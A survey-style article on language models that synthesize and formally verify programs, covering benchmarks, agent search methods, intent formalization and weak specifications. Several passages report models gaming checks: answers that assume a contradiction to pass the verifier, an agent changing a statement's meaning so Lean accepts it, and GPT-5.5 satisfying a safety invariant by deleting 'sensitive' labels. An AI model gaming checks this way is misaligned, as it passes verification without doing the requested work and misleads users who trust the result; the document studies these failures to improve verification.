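*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares language models with specialised synthesizers on four kinds of problem. The models were GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that can run on a single graphics processor. Stronger models have since replaced both.

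The largest set of problems required building controllers that respond correctly to inputs forever. A typical controller might have to grant every request eventually but never two at once. The other problems involved writing expressions in a given grammar, filling in missing parts of distributed protocols, and writing recursive functions on lists and trees.

| Problem | Number | Symbolic tool | Qwen | GPT-5 |
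|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 50 | 229 |
| Expressions from a grammar | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 96 | 143 |
| Parts of protocols | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 102 | 136 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 39 | 41 |

The symbolic tools were well ahead only on controllers. The tool ltlsynt turns the specification into a game between the controller and its environment, then works out a strategy with which the controller always wins, whereas CEGIS guesses programs and tests them. On the problems it solved, ltlsynt took 4.6 seconds on average, compared with 107 seconds for GPT-5. A separate check confirmed 354 of ltlsynt's 396 solutions and ran out of time on the other 42.

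GPT-5's result on controllers depended heavily on the output format. The 229 solutions were in SMV, the language of a model checker, but when Egolf and colleagues asked for AIGER, a low-level format for circuits, GPT-5 solved only 150 and made 145 syntax errors. Of its 204 failures in SMV, 72 occurred because it used up its token allowance and 41 because the checker ran out of time, so these were not clearly wrong answers. Another 51 answers had syntax errors, and 40 violated the specification.

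The set-up also limited the models. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Qwen could try again until its 10 or 15 minutes ran out, but it received the same prompt each time, with no feedback on its errors. On one of the recursive functions, it gave 516 answers, of which only two were distinct. Egolf and colleagues chose this set-up to test what models can do alone, so their results are a poor guide to systems in which a model receives counterexamples.

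All of these programs were small. GPT-5's solutions averaged about 70 tokens for the protocols and 87 for the recursive functions, which is a few lines of code. Even at this size, the symbolic tool Cataclyst tried almost 500 candidates on average for each recursive function it solved, while Qwen usually succeeded on the first attempt.

The tools and the models often failed on different problems. GPT-5 found 10 expressions that cvc5 missed, and together the methods solved 147 of the 148 problems in that set. On the protocols, the models solved 17 problems that PolySemist could not, and PolySemist solved 16 that neither model could. A verifier can check every answer from either source, so a user could run cvc5 first, which took less than two seconds on average, and send GPT-5 only the problems that remained.

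## Language models that write code and proof from a formal specification

In vericoding, unlike in Egolf and colleagues' comparison, the model sees the verifier's error messages and can repair its answer. For the integer square root, a Dafny task might start out like this:

```
method Sqrt(N: int) returns (r: int)
  requires N >= 0
  ensures r*r <= N < (r+1)*(r+1)
{ /* gap */ }
```

Suppose the model fills the gap with linear search and the invariant r² ≤ N. Dafny reports that it can't prove the loop terminates. The model receives its file and this message, adds the missing r ≥ 0 to the invariant, and passes on the second attempt. The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues usually allows five attempts, but it allows ten for a set of hard problems about arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean tasks follow the same procedure, with separate gaps for the function and for the proof of a theorem about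 it.

The model may add helper functions and lemmas but may not change the contract or the definitions the contract uses. To enforce this, the system takes only the text for the gaps and inserts it into a fresh copy of the original file at every attempt. It also rejects commands that skip a proof, such as `sorry` in Lean or `assume(false)` in Dafny.

Some contracts rely on a definition that the model can reuse as its answer. If the square root contract required r to equal `isqrt(N)`, and the file defined `isqrt`, the model could call that function and would have almost nothing to prove. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this in Dafny and Verus with ghost functions, which may appear in specifications and proofs but not in code that runs. The model can't call a ghost function in its running code, but it can still write code that imitates the function's definition.

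### Success rates in three languages

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, older verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries. They tested nine models from 2025, without special training, on specifications that had passed their quality checks.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
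| Specifications in the main test | 2,334 | 2,166 | 2,361 |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Solved by at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The headline results of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last row, so someone using only one model would have done considerably worse. The Lean column also omits 4,006 specifications with weaker requirements, 41.8% of which were solved by at least one model.

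The models had little trouble writing code, and most of the difficulty was in the proofs. The same study also tested models on finished Dafny programs from an older benchmark, where they only had to add the missing annotations. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 89% of these programs, compared with 68% for the best model of mid-2024.

Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. Bursuc and colleagues tested this only on VERINA tasks, and only in Dafny and Verus. The share of tasks that at least one model solved went from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. This is unsurprising if the specification already covers everything the program must do, but some specifications didn't. In a hand-checked sample of successful answers, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language, so the model had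 solved a different problem from the intended one.

The Dafny and Lean tasks differed, so the table doesn't show that Dafny is three times as easy as Lean. For example, 603 of the Lean tasks used a new notation for Hoare triples that the models had probably rarely seen. The models solved 7.6% of these, compared with 77.9% of the Dafny tasks from the same source. Without those 603 tasks, the Lean rate would have been about 33%.

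The languages also require different proofs. Rust's integers have an upper limit, as C's do, so a Verus proof of the square root program would also have to show that (r+1)² never overflows. This extra work gives a stronger guarantee than the Dafny proof. People writing Lean proofs normally watch how each step changes what remains to be proved, but the models received this information at most five times per task.

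### The same algorithms in every language

*AlgoVeri* makes the comparison fairer by using the same 77 algorithms in all three languages, with contracts that experts wrote to mean the same in each. The algorithms are also harder than most of the 2025 tasks. One inserts an element into a red-black tree, a branching structure that stays balanced because every path from top to bottom passes through the same number of "black" nodes. It is fairly easy to verify that rearranging a few nodes preserves their order, but to verify the whole insertion, the model has to prove that every path still has the same number of black nodes.

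After the verifier accepts an answer, a language model judges whether the program uses the algorithm the task requires. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how many of the 77 answers passed the verifier, and the second is how many also passed the language model's check.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, one run of 8 rounds | 38 / 33 | 11 / 9 | 18 / 9 |
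| Gemini 3 Flash, one run of 15 rounds | 43 / 31 | 20 / 19 | 7 / 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 34 / 22 | 10 / 8 | 20 / 11 |

Dafny was still the easiest language for every model. Gemini did better in Verus than in Lean, but the open model GPT-OSS did better in Lean. Even identical contracts may favour some languages. *AlgoVeri* avoids recursive definitions in its specifications, which makes some of them unnatural in Lean and probably harder to prove there.

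Some of the answers that the judge rejected used cheats, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others were correct programs that used a simpler algorithm than the one named in the task. As with linear and binary search for the square root, both algorithms satisfy the contract, so using the simpler one is a failure only if the user cares about speed.

Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds of repair. GPT-OSS soon stopped improving, and did at least as well by starting over as by making further repairs. The models also made different mistakes in each language. In Dafny, they could work mainly on the logic. In Verus they often failed to write valid syntax, and in Lean they sometimes used lemmas that don't exist.

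### Agents with more time and a library

VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, scored code, specifications and proofs separately. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but found proofs for only 4.9%. Proof was the bottleneck then, but agents have since changed this.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran the procedure of Bursuc and colleagues on 423 of their Lean specifications, including all 189 from VERINA. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 solved in 2025. This comparison may understate the progress, because Yao ran GPT-5.4 without letting it reason before answering, and Bursuc and colleagues didn't record GPT-5's reasoning setting.

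Yao then made three changes at once, letting the model reason first, work in one continuous conversation instead of starting over after each error, and search mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with a limit of ten model calls and 95.0% with a limit of 50. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which had solved none under the old procedure, solved 36.6% with ten calls and 57.0% with 50.

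More frequent checking can't explain the improvement at ten calls, because GPT-5.4 submitted only about 3.5 answers per task, fewer than the old procedure allowed. It mostly searched the library, about 17.5 times per task. Yao didn't test the three changes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

The number of calls allowed mattered most on the 62 tasks about very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of them after 10 calls, 20 after 20, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. With a limit of 20 calls, most of these tasks would have seemed beyond the model. *AlgoVeri* gave its models at most 15 rounds per run and no library search, so its low scores may likewise underestimate current agents.

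On the VERINA tasks alone, GPT-5.4 solved 182 of 189, or 96.3%. The nine 2025 models together had solved 25.4%. However, *WybeCoder* (2026), which tested agents on programs with loops and changing variables, reports that its agents proved 12 VERINA specifications unsatisfiable, meaning no program can meet them. If those 12 were among Yao's tasks, GPT-5.4 could have solved at most 177. In that case, either the two projects used different versions of the specifications, or some of the 182 successes are not valid solutions.

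*WybeCoder* also compared long runs with many short ones, on a translated and corrected version of CLEVER. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62.1% of the problems with 16 agents running for 32 turns each, but only 57.8% with 128 agents running for 8 turns each, even though the second setup allowed twice as many turns in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped much further, from 59.6% to 41.0%. A longer run lets an agent learn from earlier mistakes that a new agent would have to repeat.

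The original CLEVER benchmark requires more than vericoding. For each of its 161 Lean problems, the model has to turn a description in ordinary language into a specification, prove it equivalent to a reference specification, write the program and prove the program correct. In 2025, no system completed more than one problem from start to finish. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the benchmark, and the best result was 59 problems.

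The benchmark itself caused many of the remaining failures. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators agreed with every finding. The best agent wrote and verified a program for 92.3% of the problems with sound reference specifications. A score of 59 out of 161 is therefore a poor measure of how well agents can prove things about small programs.

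*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a Python program and has them choose which theorems to prove about a Lean version of it. The benchmark combines three measures into a score between 0 and 1: whether the Lean file is well formed, whether its proofs are complete, and whether its theorems match those that people chose for the same program. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, scored 0.29, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.22. Every file from both agents was well formed, but a language model that compared their theorems with the human-chosen ones rated the match at no more than 0.105. This poor match largely explains the low combined scores, so they aren't comparable with success rates on tasks where the specification is given.

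### Searching over partial proofs

An agent that works in one long conversation may persist with a bad idea. Tree search is the traditional remedy in automated proving. The system keeps several unfinished proofs, estimates which is most promising, extends that one, and goes back to another if it gets stuck. Earlier provers such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did this by giving each unfinished proof a numerical score.

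Yao replaced the score with a language model acting as a director. The director assigned up to four assistants to try different strategies on the same problem, for five turns each. If an assistant made progress, the director could adopt its unfinished proof, with the remaining gaps marked, and assign new assistants to fill them. This also let the system break a proof into lemmas, because an assistant could state a lemma, use it, and leave its proof for later. In a second design, the director chose between whole conversations instead of unfinished proofs, so a new assistant could use everything an earlier one had found.

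| Method with GPT-5.4 on 423 tasks | 10 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one conversation | 60.3% | 95.0% |
| Search over unfinished proofs | 43.7% | 67.8% |
| Search over conversations | 56.5% | 88.2% |

Both designs did worse than the single agent, even though all three had the same number of calls. In the first design, each new assistant received the unfinished proof but not the library searches behind it, so it spent its few turns looking up lemmas again. It made more than 11 searches per submitted answer, about twice as many as the single agent. Passing on the conversation fixed much of this problem.

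Search had a slight advantage on the hardest problems when the budget was small. On the tasks about very large numbers, it solved 35.5% within 20 calls, and the single agent solved 32.3%. By 30 calls the single agent was ahead, with 67.7% against 51.6%. Trying several strategies probably helps find a workable one, but completing a long proof takes uninterrupted work.

These results show that a new search method needs to be compared with a plain agent on the same budget. Even Yao's weaker design would have looked like a large improvement over the old procedure's 24.6%. The results don't rule out other kinds of search, such as those that AlphaProof and other specially trained provers use.

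### From functions to repositories

Nearly all of these tasks involve writing one short function. Real software has many functions that rely on one another, and a proof about one may need facts about several others. Suppose a program stores bank accounts in a list, and its specification requires that a transfer leave the total balance unchanged. If the same account appeared twice in the list, a transfer might update both copies and change the total. The proof therefore needs the invariant that no account appears twice. Every function that adds or changes accounts has to preserve this invariant, even if its specification doesn't involve transfers.

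*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can write code and proofs from formal specifications for whole repositories. It turned 43 existing projects into Lean tasks, 30 from Python and 13 from languages for verified software. The projects range from data structures to blockchain protocols and distributed systems. Each task fixes the data types, function interfaces and specifications, and the agent writes the functions and proofs. The tasks contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total.

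The agents had 90 minutes per repository and could use Lean throughout. In a second version of each task, they received working code and had to write only the proofs. The table shows how many of the 43 repositories each agent completed by proving every specification.

| Model | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
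| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Ten repositories went unsolved by every agent in both versions. The time limit explains part of the difference between models, because the two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out.

When it wrote both code and proof, the strongest agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and finished 27 of 43 repositories. An average repository has 63 specifications, so if the agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each one, it would finish such a repository about once in 5,000 attempts. Its failures must therefore have been concentrated in the 16 repositories it left unfinished. Nine of those had more than ten specifications still to prove, and Ye and colleagues found that these specifications typically depended on the same few missing invariants. More attempts at the individual proofs wouldn't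 have helped until the agent found those invariants.

Specifications requiring an output to account for all the relevant inputs failed most often, at 47.1%. An agent can't prove such a property by looking at a single function call. Specifications that called the same function repeatedly or used a definition supplied with the task also failed more often. Referring to several functions or to another file made little difference. The difficulty apparently depends more on what the agent has to reason about than on how many files the code spans.

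Completed repositories relied heavily on shared lemmas. In the median case, helper lemmas made up more than 70% of the lines of proof, and in 80 of the 82 completed runs at least one lemma supported several specifications. Ye and colleagues measured how long a chain of lemmas each specification needed in one agent's completed proofs. When the other agents wrote code and proof, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 50.6% of those with chains of four or more. The specifications with long chains may be harder, so this doesn't prove that telling an agent to write more lemmas would help.

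Mathlib has many lemmas about numbers and lists, but none about data types that a project defines itself, so an agent must find those lemmas in the repository or prove them. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) collects 500 such proofs from open-source Lean projects, with all the definitions and lemmas they depend on across files. In Dalek Bench, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* uses, models must similarly complete or repair proofs in an existing project without changing its specification. Both benchmarks supply the code, so neither tests whether an agent can choose an implementation that is easier to verify.

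In *Vero*, Ye and colleagues found that agents sometimes did better when they wrote the code themselves. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. But writing the code also created new ways to fail, since a change to one function could break proofs elsewhere in the repository. Across all agents, 13 attempts succeeded only when the agent wrote the code, and 17 succeeded only when it received working code.

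Agents seldom made full use of their freedom to change the code. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting typically settled on an implementation within 30 minutes and spent the remaining hour on proofs. When agents got stuck on a proof, they generally kept working on it instead of rewriting the function to make it easier to verify. The task allowed them to develop code and proof together, but for most of the run they were in effect verifying their own code post hoc.

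## From stated intent to a formal specification

Each of the 43 repositories in *Vero* came with a finished formal specification, but someone who asks an AI system for a program usually has only a request in ordinary language. A person or a model has to turn that request into a specification, and no later proof will show whether the specification matches the request.

The user's intent isn't a formula, so nothing can be proved about it, and the user may not have settled on what they want. Writing the intent down formally only produces a second specification that could also be wrong, as about half of the reference specifications in CLEVER were.

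Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Everyone else has to rely on evidence, such as examples or the user's answers to questions. One example can be enough to prove a specification wrong, but examples can't prove that it matches the intent, however many there are.

### Two readings of one request

Lahiri's main example is a request to remove the duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 2, 3], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3]. It could also drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3]. If count(x, L) is the number of times x occurs in the list L, the two postconditions are:

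- Keep one copy: for every x, count(x, output) is 1 if count(x, input) ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Drop repeated numbers: for every x, count(x, output) is 1 if count(x, input) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

The two formulas differ by a single symbol, and a verifier could prove a program correct against either one. Both require the same output for any list without repeats, so testing a program on [1, 2, 3] doesn't show which one the user meant. Asking the user whether [1, 2, 2, 3] should become [1, 2, 3] or [1, 3] rules out one formula, and the user can answer without reading either.

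One example rarely resolves every ambiguity, though. Neither postcondition mentions order, so [3, 1, 2] would also be an acceptable result of keeping one copy. Even if the user wants to preserve the original order, the program could keep either the first or the last copy of each number. For [1, 2, 1], keeping the first gives [1, 2] and keeping the last gives [2, 1]. For [1, 2, 2, 3], both give [1, 2, 3], so the user's first answer doesn't show which one they want.

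Specification writers can also easily leave out a clause. Lahiri writes the "drop repeated numbers" reading as two assertions: every number in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the output. For the input [1, 2, 2, 3], the output [1, 1, 3] satisfies both, even though it repeats 1. To rule it out, the specification needs a third assertion, that the output has no repeats.

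### Tests for specifications

The simplest method is to have a model translate the request directly into a specification and then test it. Testing requires only inputs and outputs that the specification should accept or reject, not a program. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of test and illustrates them with a program that finds the first position of a number k in a sorted array, counting from 0, and returns −1 if k isn't there.

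| Test | Example | Faulty specification that the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Requires each number to be larger than the one before |
| Reject an invalid input | [3, 2, 3] | Checks the array's length but not its order |
| Accept a correct output | −1 for k = 24 in the first array | Requires the output to be a position in the array |
| Reject a wrong output | 3 for k = 20 in the first array | Allows any position that contains k |

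These faults have different consequences. If the postcondition allows any position that contains k, a verifier can certify a program that returns 3 instead of 1. If the postcondition doesn't allow −1, the verifier will reject correct programs, so somebody will probably notice. A precondition that excludes repeated numbers is harder to spot because it makes the proof easier. The program passes verification, but the guarantee doesn't cover inputs such as [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. If a precondition excludes every input, the proof is vacuous.

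(Researchers describe these properties as soundness and completeness but don't agree on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts everything correct, while Agarwal and colleagues call it sound if it accepts nothing incorrect.)

Correct outputs are easy to collect from existing tests, but wrong ones need another source. One method Lahiri describes is to alter correct outputs and count how many altered ones the specification rejects. The method exposed a flaw in a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the common elements of two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays and prohibited repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it.

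Altered outputs may not resemble the mistakes programmers make, so Agarwal and colleagues took many of their tests from Codeforces, a programming contest site. After a program passes the official tests, other competitors can try to "hack" it by submitting an input that makes it fail. If the program gives a wrong answer, the specification must reject that answer. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the precondition must reject the input.

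### Comparing the request, the code and the specification

Another approach is to check whether several descriptions of the same program agree. Clover, a 2024 system for Dafny, compares a program's code, its description in ordinary language and its formal annotations. One of its checks detects weak specifications by having a model reconstruct the code from the annotations alone and comparing the result with the original. If a specification for removing duplicates required only that every number in the output also be in the input, the model might write a program that returns the list unchanged, which would not match the original code.

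Agreement between a description, code and specification is weaker evidence that they match the user's intent when one model wrote all three. If the model took "remove the duplicates" to mean "keep one copy of each value", all three would probably agree, and a user who wanted every copy of a repeated value removed would get no warning.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriEquivBench, a set of 2,389 algorithmic problems that scores whether Dafny can prove a model's code and specification equivalent. A specification that allowed the output [1, 1, 3] would fail if the code never returned it. But equivalence is too strict when the user doesn't care about the order of the output, because the code always returns one order while the specification should allow several. An equivalence check also can't detect a misreading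 that the code and specification share. Yang and colleagues add that the score only works for specifications simple enough for Dafny's solver.

### Questions for the user

A system can ask users to clarify their intent without making them read formulas. TiCoder, which Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It then proposes an output for one of these inputs and asks the user whether it is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, a user might reject [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. TiCoder would then discard every program that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged AI-generated code 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The method can't find an ambiguity if all the candidates resolve it the same way.

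Cunha (2026), in *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, tested a similar idea on reactions, the rules that connect the parts of an application in concept design. Concept design builds software from small, self-contained components, and a reaction triggers an action in one component in response to an action in another. In one of Cunha's three applications, one component keeps messages that a system failed to process, known as dead messages, and another labels messages. Staff often copy dead messages to less protected storage, so the specification is the invariant that no dead message may have the label "sensitive".

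GPT-5.5 proposed reactions, a second agent translated them into the specification language Alloy, and a bounded model checker searched for violations. If the checker found one, GPT-5.5 received the counterexample and tried again. The checker covered only sequences of up to 10 steps with at most three objects of each type, so a "verified" result does not rule out violations beyond those limits.

Given only the invariants, GPT-5.5 reached a verified design within two attempts in all nine runs, three for each application. But two of the designs for the message application kept the invariant true by removing the "sensitive" label, and the third did so by not allowing anyone to add the label to a dead message. All three left the sensitive data where it was. For each of the other two applications, a course forum and a service for sharing evidence files, GPT-5.5 produced three plausible designs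 that differed from one another.

Cunha then added scenarios, which are short sequences of actions that the user marks as allowed or forbidden. Two were enough for one version of the message application:

- Forbidden: submit a message, label it sensitive, mark it as failed.
- Allowed: submit a message, mark it as failed, label it sensitive, retry it.

With these, GPT-5.5 made it an error for a sensitive message to fail and had the system retry a dead message as soon as somebody labelled it sensitive. The model checker can test a design against a scenario, but not against an instruction in English.

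Cunha defined twelve intended designs, four for each application, and ran each method three times per design. The initial scenarios produced the intended design in all three runs for 10 of the 12 designs, compared with 8 for English instructions. After one revision where needed, these counts rose to 12 and 11. The advantage is slight, and Cunha defined the designs, wrote both kinds of guidance and judged the results by hand. The evidence that the invariants alone were insufficient is stronger.

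Most sets of scenarios were easy to correct by adding more, but GPT-5.5 sometimes generalized too little from them. One intended design required retrying all the other dead messages before deleting a sensitive one. Its scenario had two dead messages, so GPT-5.5 wrote a rule that worked only when there were exactly two. Adding a scenario with three fixed this. Claude Fable 5 found all twelve intended designs from the initial scenarios, although Cunha ran it only once per design.

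Users may not know which scenarios to write, so Cunha also had GPT-5.5 propose them for the user to classify. With 10 proposed scenarios, all three runs gave the intended design in 5 of the 12 cases, and with 20 they did so in 9. Most failures occurred because the proposed scenarios omitted an important case. In one version of the evidence application, sharing an encrypted file was supposed to trigger its decryption. Even with 20 scenarios, none covered sharing a file just after storing it.

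### How often models get the specification right

Agarwal and colleagues tested models on 581 Codeforces problems. For each problem, an agent had $2.50 and 75 minutes to write a specification in Verus. It could check its work on three sample tests, all of which showed valid inputs or correct outputs. The specification then had to pass every hidden test, an average of about 234 per problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because they often wrote invalid syntax. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. So on nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted everything it should have but also accepted an invalid input or an incorrect output.

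A model's judgment is not a reliable substitute for such tests. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own incorrect specifications, it approved 49.

A mistake in the specification also carries through to the program and its proof. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) had four models write a specification and then a program to satisfy it, for 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. People had listed what each specification needed to cover, and an automatic procedure checked whether the model's version implied every item on the list. On average, 71.0% of the programs verified against the model's own specification, but only about 44% of attempts both verified and covered the full requirement. By this measure, the proofs for more than a third of the verified programs covered less than the user had asked for.

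Verifier feedback does little about this problem, because it helps the model satisfy whatever specification it has written. When DeepSeek V3.2 could use the feedback to repair its C programs, the number that passed verification rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also covered the full requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of detecting weak specifications. It collected 7,081 verified programs from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which had written both the contracts and the proofs. In one example, the program has to return a shortest list from a collection, but the contract requires only that the result have the right length. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow the program to return [9].

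Each contract was checked for vacuity, tested, and compared with a reference contract. Only 42.3% passed all three checks, but the rest were not necessarily wrong. Of the contracts with at least one warning, 55% were flagged only because Verus could not prove that they implied the reference or followed from it, and such a proof can fail even when the implication is true. The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the contracts, usually with a concrete counterexample. Passing the tests did not establish equivalence, since Verus could prove only 63.2% of the contracts that passed them equivalent to the reference.

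Wang and colleagues also reviewed 61 suspicious references out of 762 and judged that 36 were probably defective. Eleven of the verified programs had failed the comparison with one of these 36. After the researchers repaired the reference, 10 of the 11 programs had equivalent contracts.

Yang and colleagues report a much lower success rate, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the specifications. They had models write specifications in Rocq for 164 short Python functions from the HumanEval benchmark. To pass, a specification had to accept a set of correct examples, 756 on average, and a model had to prove each acceptance in Rocq. The best result was 28.0%, by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. When the same model tried to prove the acceptances for expert-written specifications, only 30.5% passed. The main limit was the model's ability to find proofs, so the test can't show how far its specifications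 fell short of the experts'.

Newer models may make far fewer translation errors, according to a study of mathematical statements. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two other checks by language models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Most of the agent's improvement in producing valid statements came from Lean's feedback, but nearly half of the additional valid statements failed the check for faithfulness. Sometimes the agent had made Lean accept a statement by changing its meaning.

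GPT-5.2 judged 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to be faithful. A closer review of the 54 valid translations it rejected found real errors in only 4. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. Even so, the results suggest that the best models now rarely mistranslate a clear mathematical statement.

A textbook theorem is usually close to a complete statement already, but we can't assume that a request for a program is. "Remove the duplicates" doesn't specify whether to keep one copy of a repeated value, giving [1, 2, 3], or drop it entirely, giving [1, 3], and no translator can recover that choice from the words. Lahiri therefore reserves "autoformalization" for translating a complete text and uses "intent formalization" for working out what an incomplete request should mean. Better translation reduces the errors that Agarwal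 and colleagues measured, but the user still has to decide which result they want.

### The cost of writing specifications

Researchers disagree about whether specifications are worth the effort. Yang and colleagues argue that writing a precise one often takes more work than verifying the program. Their 164 specifications took experts several person-weeks. One of the functions sorts the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leaves the others alone. Python can do this in one line:

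`l[::3] = sorted(l[::3])`

The specification needs three conditions: the elements at every third position are in ascending order, the elements at the other positions stay the same, and the output is a rearrangement of the input. Without the last condition, a program could put 0 at every third position and still satisfy the other two.

Models can also be worse at writing specifications than at writing code. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification, all with a single correct answer for each input. The model solved 153 of them in Python. The comparison somewhat favors Python, because the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs, which a contest program never receives, and because the model had probably been trained on far more Python than Verus.

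A more complete specification can also make it harder to produce a program that verifies. Qian and colleagues had models list the individual requirements before writing the specification. This raised average coverage of the requirements from 72% to 78%, but the share of programs that verified fell from 71.0% to 65.6%. The share that both covered the requirements and verified rose by less than two percentage points.

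Lahiri argues that even a partial specification can be useful. A specification can be a few tests, assertions that run with the program, or a full contract for a verifier, depending on how much reliability the user needs. Model-written assertions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from large Java projects. A single invariant for a data structure can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

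The disagreement comes partly from the size of the examples. A function that does one small thing may need a specification as long as its code. For larger programs, important properties, such as the requirement that a bank transfer leave the total balance unchanged, can be much shorter than the code. TensorLean's specifications were likewise far shorter than the GPU kernels they describe.

The value of a partial specification also depends on how the program is produced. "No number occurs twice in the output" is correct under both readings of the duplicates request and takes one line to write. An empty list always satisfies it, but a programmer who has read the request is unlikely to return one, so the specification is a useful check for more likely mistakes. A system that looks for any program satisfying the specification could well return an empty list. Cunha's invariant for dead messages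 was just as short and easy to review, and GPT-5.5 satisfied it by removing the labels.

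## What a successful proof can leave unproved

The model checker correctly accepted the designs that removed the "sensitive" labels, because they satisfied the invariant Cunha had given it. A program with a valid machine-checked proof can likewise do the wrong thing if the theorem requires too little, if the proof is about a model that differs from the program people run, or if the compiler, the proof checker or other software the proof relies on has a bug.

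### Weak postconditions

Suppose a function should return a list of numbers in ascending order. The obvious postcondition is

for all i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A function that always returns the empty list satisfies a sorting postcondition that requires only that the output be in order, because an empty list has no elements out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules that function out, but not one that returns a list of zeros. Requiring both lists to contain the same distinct numbers rules out the zeros but still allows [2, 1, 1] to become [1, 2, 2]. The postcondition is complete only when it also requires each number to occur equally often in the input and the output, which Dafny writes as `multiset(output) == multiset(input)`.

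A function that sorts correctly satisfies all these versions, so a successful proof doesn't show whether a clause is missing. Breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the proof fails can reveal the gap. In the linear search for the square root, changing the loop test from (r+1)² ≤ N to (r+1)² < N makes the program return 2 for N = 9. A verifier with the full postcondition rejects the changed program. If the postcondition were only r² ≤ N, the verifier would accept it, which would reveal that N < (r+1)² was missing.

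Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *DafnyCert*. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows several for some input. To show that a specification is strong, their tool writes a program that calls the function twice on the same input, then checks whether Dafny can prove the two results equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the function's contract, so this proof can succeed only if the contract determines the output. To show that a specification is weak, the tool alters the function until it finds a version that still verifies but gives a different result on some input.

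One tested function computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its contract required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returned 462. A version that always returned 0 also passed the verifier.

Of 3,910 verified functions from two benchmarks, 3,323 had weak specifications. Many were already labelled weak, but the labels were least reliable when they rated a specification strong. In VeriEquivBench's single-function files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, people assigned the labels by hand and called 19 weak specifications strong, out of 218 in total.

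A specification can be weak without being faulty, for example when the user doesn't care about the order of the output, and a strong specification can still require the wrong output.

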